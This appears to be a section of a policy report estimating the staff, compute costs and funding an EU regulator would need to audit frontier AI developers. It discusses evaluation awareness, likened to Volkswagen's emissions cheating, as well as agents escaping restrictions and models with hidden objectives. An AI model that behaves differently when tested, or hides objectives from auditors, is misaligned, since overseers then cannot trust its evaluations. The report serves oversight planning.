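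Evaluation awareness is much like Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, with the important difference that a model can learn to recognise tests during training without anyone at the company intending it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, so there were people who knew and files that proved it. With a model, interviews and internal emails might reveal nothing, and an honest developer could sign a false statement.

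Ordinary use is also harder to measure for AI than for cars. An instrument in an exhaust pipe gives a reading every second, and a day's drive is enough to expose a car that pollutes all the time. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks would pass a similar trial nearly every time. A checker looking for rare failures would have to examine a very large number of real conversations, which raises privacy problems.

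The road tests alone did not make Volkswagen admit the deception. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. California's regulators tested the cars again, found that they still polluted too much, and refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models. Volkswagen then admitted the deception in September 2015, 16 months after the university published its results. Developers can release and replace several generations of frontier models in that time. The EU, California and New York also let developers release a model without prior approval, so a regulator with a suspicious result would have to act against a product that people were already using.

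## How many people, how much time and how much money checking would take

The European Commission can demand weights, logs and raw test results, but it needs people to examine them. About 40 people work in the AI Office's safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models. On the assumptions below, checking ten developers thoroughly every year would take twice that many people working full time.

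### Who is available now

Published staff figures for the AI Office vary because they cover different groups. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff before enforcement began, over 40 of them in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower number for the unit on 28 July. The *New York Times* put it at about 40 in late September (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The safety unit and a second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, had 71 people in total when enforcement began (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

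The two units should grow in 2027. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 contract posts, which depend on the budget. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people, but these may be the same posts. *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) described an earlier plan to hire 53 people, but that plan also covered other work, including a sandbox where companies could try out AI systems under supervision.

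The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported their appointment in June. The panel adds expertise but little working time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission may appoint one lead expert and two contributors for each task, and pays them only for tasks the Office requests. If every member worked 20 days a year, the panel would supply about five person-years.

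The Office also buys some technical help. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a tender worth €9.08 million for help with monitoring compliance and assessing risks. If contractors charged €200,000 per person-year, that would pay for about 45 person-years over the life of the contracts.

Elsewhere, the bodies with the most expertise have the least legal power. The UK AI Security Institute started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By 2025 the institute had over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in funding, but it tests models only if developers agree. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also relies on voluntary agreements. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024.

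California's SB 53 did not create an inspection agency, so the attorney general's existing staff must do any checking. New York's new office starts supervising developers in January 2027.

The independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research each had at most a few dozen staff in 2025. METR depends largely on donations, including about $17 million promised in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a donors' group. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to work on one question, a total of two person-years.

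Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, has recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models in the EU. Christoph reports that Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. In September 2026, eight think tanks asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech website.

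### An estimate with adjustable assumptions

Suppose a regulator supervises ten developers. Each year, 12 people spend six months on an in-depth audit of each developer, covering its training records, tests, safeguards and decisions. Each developer also releases four models or major updates a year, and four people spend six weeks checking each one. With 46 working weeks in a year, the number of person-years is:

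D × (A × M / 12 + R × P × W / 46)

If 12 people spend 6 months on an in-depth audit of each of 10 developers, the audits take 10 × 12 × 6/12 = 60 person-years. If each developer has 4 releases and 4 people spend 6 weeks checking each one, the release checks take 10 × 4 × 4 × 6/46 ≈ 21 person-years, counting 46 working weeks in a year. The total is about 81 person-years.

These assumptions allow more staff time than current practice. An in-depth audit would take six person-years, three times what Apollo is committing to OpenAI. A release check would take 120 working days, while the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach took three researchers six days each at OpenAI's offices. But Apollo is studying only one kind of behaviour. An auditor would also have to account for compute, search training data, compare filter logs and check how each alert was resolved.

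| Assumption changed | Person-years |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| 5 developers | 40 |
| 30 developers | 243 |
| 8 releases per developer | 102 |
| In-depth audit every two years | 51 |
| 20 people on each in-depth audit | 121 |
| Two weeks for each release check | 67 |
| 6 people for three months on each audit, and two weeks for each release check | 22 |

The number of developers matters most. More than 30 companies received the AI Office's first requests, but many of them presumably don't make frontier models and would need much lighter checks.

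The formula also assumes that everyone spends all their time checking. Staff also answer complaints, write legal decisions, train new colleagues and deal with companies' lawyers. If these tasks took a third of their time, the regulator would need 121 people to supply 81 person-years. The 160 people Pour Demain recommends would supply about 107 person-years, enough for 13 developers. By this measure, its recommendation is reasonable and not especially ambitious.

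The safety unit's 40 people would supply about 27 person-years. They could check all 40 releases and would have almost enough time left for one in-depth audit. Adding the compliance unit and the 2027 posts would bring the total to 111 people and 74 person-years, which is close to the estimate. However, many of these people are or will be lawyers and administrators. The Office has also gained responsibility for many AI systems that developers build on their own models.

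A regulator staffed for the yearly average would be short of people in busy periods. On average, about five release checks would be under way at once, occupying 21 people. If releases came at random, nine or more checks would overlap about 8 per cent of the time, and they would need at least 36 people. Competing developers often release models close together, so the peaks would probably be worse. To cover them, the regulator could move people from the in-depth audits, start some checks late or keep contractors on call.

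### What the computing would cost

Rerunning tests costs much less than employing people to interpret them. Kapoor and colleagues, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), ran AI agents on tasks 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. At that price, rerunning 20 tests of 500 tasks each would cost about $18,000 per release, or $740,000 for all 40 releases.

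Long tasks cost far more. If an agent worked for many hours on each task and used $100 of computing, 20 tests of 100 tasks each would cost $200,000 per release and $8 million a year. A regulator could reduce this cost by running fewer tasks when the reported score is far from a threshold.

In-depth audits also need computing. The investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 worth, so ten audits on that scale would cost about $4 million. Repeating 1 per cent of Heron's training would take 200 chips 40 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, this would cost $576,000, or nearly $6 million for ten such models.

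The short tests, audits and partial retraining would together cost $10 million to $11 million a year. Running tests on sealed hardware would add to this.

### Why regulators struggle to hire

Money is the most obvious obstacle. Transformer reported that AI Office salaries ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000, while AI companies offered some researchers more than $1 million a year. Matching those offers for 81 people would cost at least $81 million a year, well above the Office's funding, which Transformer put at $55 million. Many people accept lower pay for public service, but they can also choose another public employer. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it could work like "great startups within government" because it had escaped much of the usual bureaucracy.

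The Commission's hiring rules further limit whom it can recruit. Applicants for the 2027 posts must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and be registered for the EU's standard selection tests, which they must pass before the Commission can hire them. Those hired get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years at most, after which they must leave or find another type of post.

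The 40 posts are also for four kinds of staff: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The call lists ten technical specialisms, including AI safety, security, auditing and computing infrastructure. If half the posts went to technology specialists, each specialism would have two people.

Security clearance takes time and excludes some candidates. The British clearance for regular access to secret material normally requires five years of UK residence. Checkers who handle model weights or detailed tests of biological weapons knowledge need careful vetting, but a regulator could reserve these tasks for a small cleared team and let others start on less sensitive documents.

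Independence rules also limit the supply of qualified checkers, because most people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at a developer. While they serve, members of the EU's scientific panel can't work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rule doesn't exclude former employees, who may know where a company keeps unfavorable results. The panel's nationality rules are stricter, requiring at least four-fifths of members to be nationals of an EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. That leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, including Americans and Britons.

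Checkers also need a secure place to work. If each team of 12 used a secure room for six months, ten audits a year would require five rooms. Most leading developers are in the United States, so the AI Office would have to send teams there or build a facility in Europe that those companies trusted with their models' weights.

Private organizations could supply some of the missing people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small evaluators form consortia so that they can share experts in biology, security and governance. They also want governments to require audits from companies that sell AI to the state, and to protect good-faith researchers and auditors from legal action. Steady demand for audits would give people a reason to train as auditors. None of this would produce experienced auditors immediately, and expanding too fast could lower their quality.

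### Who could pay

Nuclear regulation shows how a government can charge companies for inspections without letting them choose their inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had nearly 2,900 posts in 2024, when the country had 94 working reactors at 54 sites. Many of its staff licensed new designs or supervised other uses of radioactive material, but it also normally kept at least two resident inspectors at each site, more than 100 people in all.

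By law, the NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges about $300 an hour for licensing and inspections, plus an annual fee of roughly $5 million per reactor. At the same hourly rate, 81 person-years of AI checking would cost about $45 million, or $4.5 million per developer. AI specialists may cost more than nuclear inspectors. At twice the rate, each developer would pay about $9 million.

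A flat fee would take a larger share of revenue from smaller developers. A fee of $4.5 million would be nearly 1 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million, California's threshold for large developers, but a trivial share for Alphabet. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover exceeds €9 billion, so a fee of 0.01 per cent of turnover would raise about €30 million from Alphabet alone.

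The EU charges very large online platforms up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide annual net income for supervision under the Digital Services Act. Using the same formula for AI would be a mistake, because a developer that spent everything it earned on new chips would have no net income and pay nothing. A fee based on revenue or training compute would avoid this. New York's law already makes large developers help pay for its new office.

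Compulsory fees carry less risk than an ordinary audit contract because a developer can't withhold payment after a bad report. But a regulator that charges by the hour has little reason to finish early, and one that depends on fees from a few companies may be reluctant to remove any of them from the market. Legislators can reduce both problems by fixing the total budget in advance and dividing it among developers by a formula. That would also give the AI Office steadier funding than it has now, since its 2027 posts depend on both next year's budget and negotiations over the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034.

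### Sharing work and standardizing documents

Several governments want to check the same models. If three of them would each spend 21 person-years checking the same 40 releases, sharing one set of results could save 42 person-years. Christoph reports that the EU, the United States, Japan, Britain and other governments are working on common methods and documentation standards through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

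Common methods are easier to share than confidential results. The UK institute obtains access by agreement, and a developer may refuse to let it pass what it learns to a regulator that can impose fines. If developers expected the results of voluntary tests to be used as evidence in Brussels, they might stop agreeing to the tests. Politics is another obstacle. Uuk's October newsletter describes Virkkunen calling for closer cooperation between national AI safety organizations while acknowledging that the US government opposes international regulation.

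In the November open letter described earlier, three think tanks also asked the EU to support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk. A joint body could employ specialists that no single government could keep busy. But if every government relied on it, its mistakes might go unnoticed. Some duplication is worth paying for, such as having two governments independently repeat a few of the most important tests.

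Standard documents would save time more quickly. If a common format for test settings, transcripts and version histories cut release checks from six weeks to four, the regulator would save about seven person-years. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that developers make unreported judgements about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. It proposes a standard public taxonomy, which would make these choices visible without telling developers which ones to make.

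This would help a checker who otherwise has to reconstruct such judgements from meeting notes. For example, Heron's developer would have to explain why it stopped after one attempt per question on the laboratory-troubleshooting test. The developer could still write a plausible reason afterwards, so the checker would also want the date of the decision.

### Embedding evaluators

Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, according to Martino Lena. Three people at each of ten companies would make 30 staff. They would already know the company's systems when a new model arrived, and could learn of an incident in time to act. At OpenAI, for example, someone from a regulator could have challenged the decision to continue testing after the alert of 27 June.

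Embedded evaluators can also lose their independence. They eat lunch with the people they supervise, depend on them for explanations and may hope to work for them. The NRC has normally limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site. AI evaluators should probably move much sooner, since a frontier developer's models and practices change faster than a reactor's do. But rotation takes time, because each new evaluator must learn the company's systems.

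Current EU law doesn't clearly provide for such teams, since Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act don't mention permanent staff inside a company. Developers outside the EU would probably have to agree to the teams. They could then limit what the teams saw, as OpenAI has done in its pilot.

Embedded evaluators would work better alongside outside teams than in place of them. They know which records to request, while outsiders are more likely to question practices that everyone at the company accepts. A regulator that could afford only a few embedded staff should place them where internal models have the widest permissions and the least monitoring.

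### Letting AI do some of the checking

AI tools can already read logs, compare versions and rerun tests. Suppose an auditor has 10,000 agent transcripts, 20 of which show an agent escaping its restrictions. Reading them all at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours, or 2.7 person-years. If a tool caught 18 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, people would need to read only 118 transcripts, which would take 59 hours.

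If people read 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts, they would have only about a 6 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two that the tool missed. Planting altered transcripts with known violations would be more useful. If the tool found all 60 planted violations, the auditor could be about 95 per cent confident that it catches at least 95 per cent of violations of that kind. It might still miss a kind that nobody had thought to plant.

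Published results suggest that auditors need such tests. The investigators at OpenAI who used GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts took some time to notice its errors. In *FinancialAuditBench*, some AI agents relied on a client's documents when they needed outside evidence. An auditor could easily miss either failure in a well-written summary.

Harder investigations have produced weaker results. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team with only API access failed. When Anthropic gave a similar task to AI agents in 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Models have improved greatly since then, so current agents would probably succeed more often. The experiment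 is still a good template because the researchers knew the right answer and could count the failures.

A regulator should also avoid relying only on a developer's own model to check that developer's records. Two models from different companies would be less likely to miss the same problems, though similar training could still give them some of the same weaknesses. If confidential logs have to stay on the developer's premises, the auditor could run an open-weight model there. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarize information that is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. A trusted person with access to the originals would then need to check some of the summaries.

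Governments could share the job of testing these tools. One institute could keep a secret collection of altered logs, false test scores and incomplete model inventories, and measure how many problems each tool found. It would have to replace the collection regularly so that toolmakers didn't learn what was in it. If reliable tools halved the time needed for half of the work, the estimate would fall from 81 to about 61 person-years. People would still have to interview staff, judge explanations and defend the findings in court.

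### What 20, 80 or 200 specialists could check

The following figures assume ten developers, the original audit and release times, no savings from AI, and specialists who spend two-thirds of their time checking.

| Specialists | Person-years for checking | Release checks | In-depth audits | Person-years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 14 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 0 |
| 80 | 53 | 40 of 40 | 5 of 10 | 2 |
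| 200 | 133 | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 52 |

A regulator with 20 specialists could not check most releases. AI Founders expects enforcement by a team of 36 to be selective and driven by complaints. That could work reasonably well if employees and customers reported serious problems, but it would miss problems known only to a small research team. The regulator should therefore choose at random some of the 14 releases it checks, so that no developer can count on avoiding a check. It could also do cheaper checks on every developer, such as comparing compute figures with electricity bills.

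With 80 specialists, the regulator could check every release and audit each developer in depth every two years. A developer might replace its best model several times between audits, so the regulator would depend heavily on release checks and incident reports to decide when to audit a developer early. The regulator could also skip two in-depth audits and use the time to place one person permanently at each developer.

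With 200 specialists, the auditing body could audit all ten developers in depth every year, check every release and keep three people inside each company. That would leave about 22 person-years, enough for a second team to repeat three of the audits from the original evidence and for a few people to test the AI tools.
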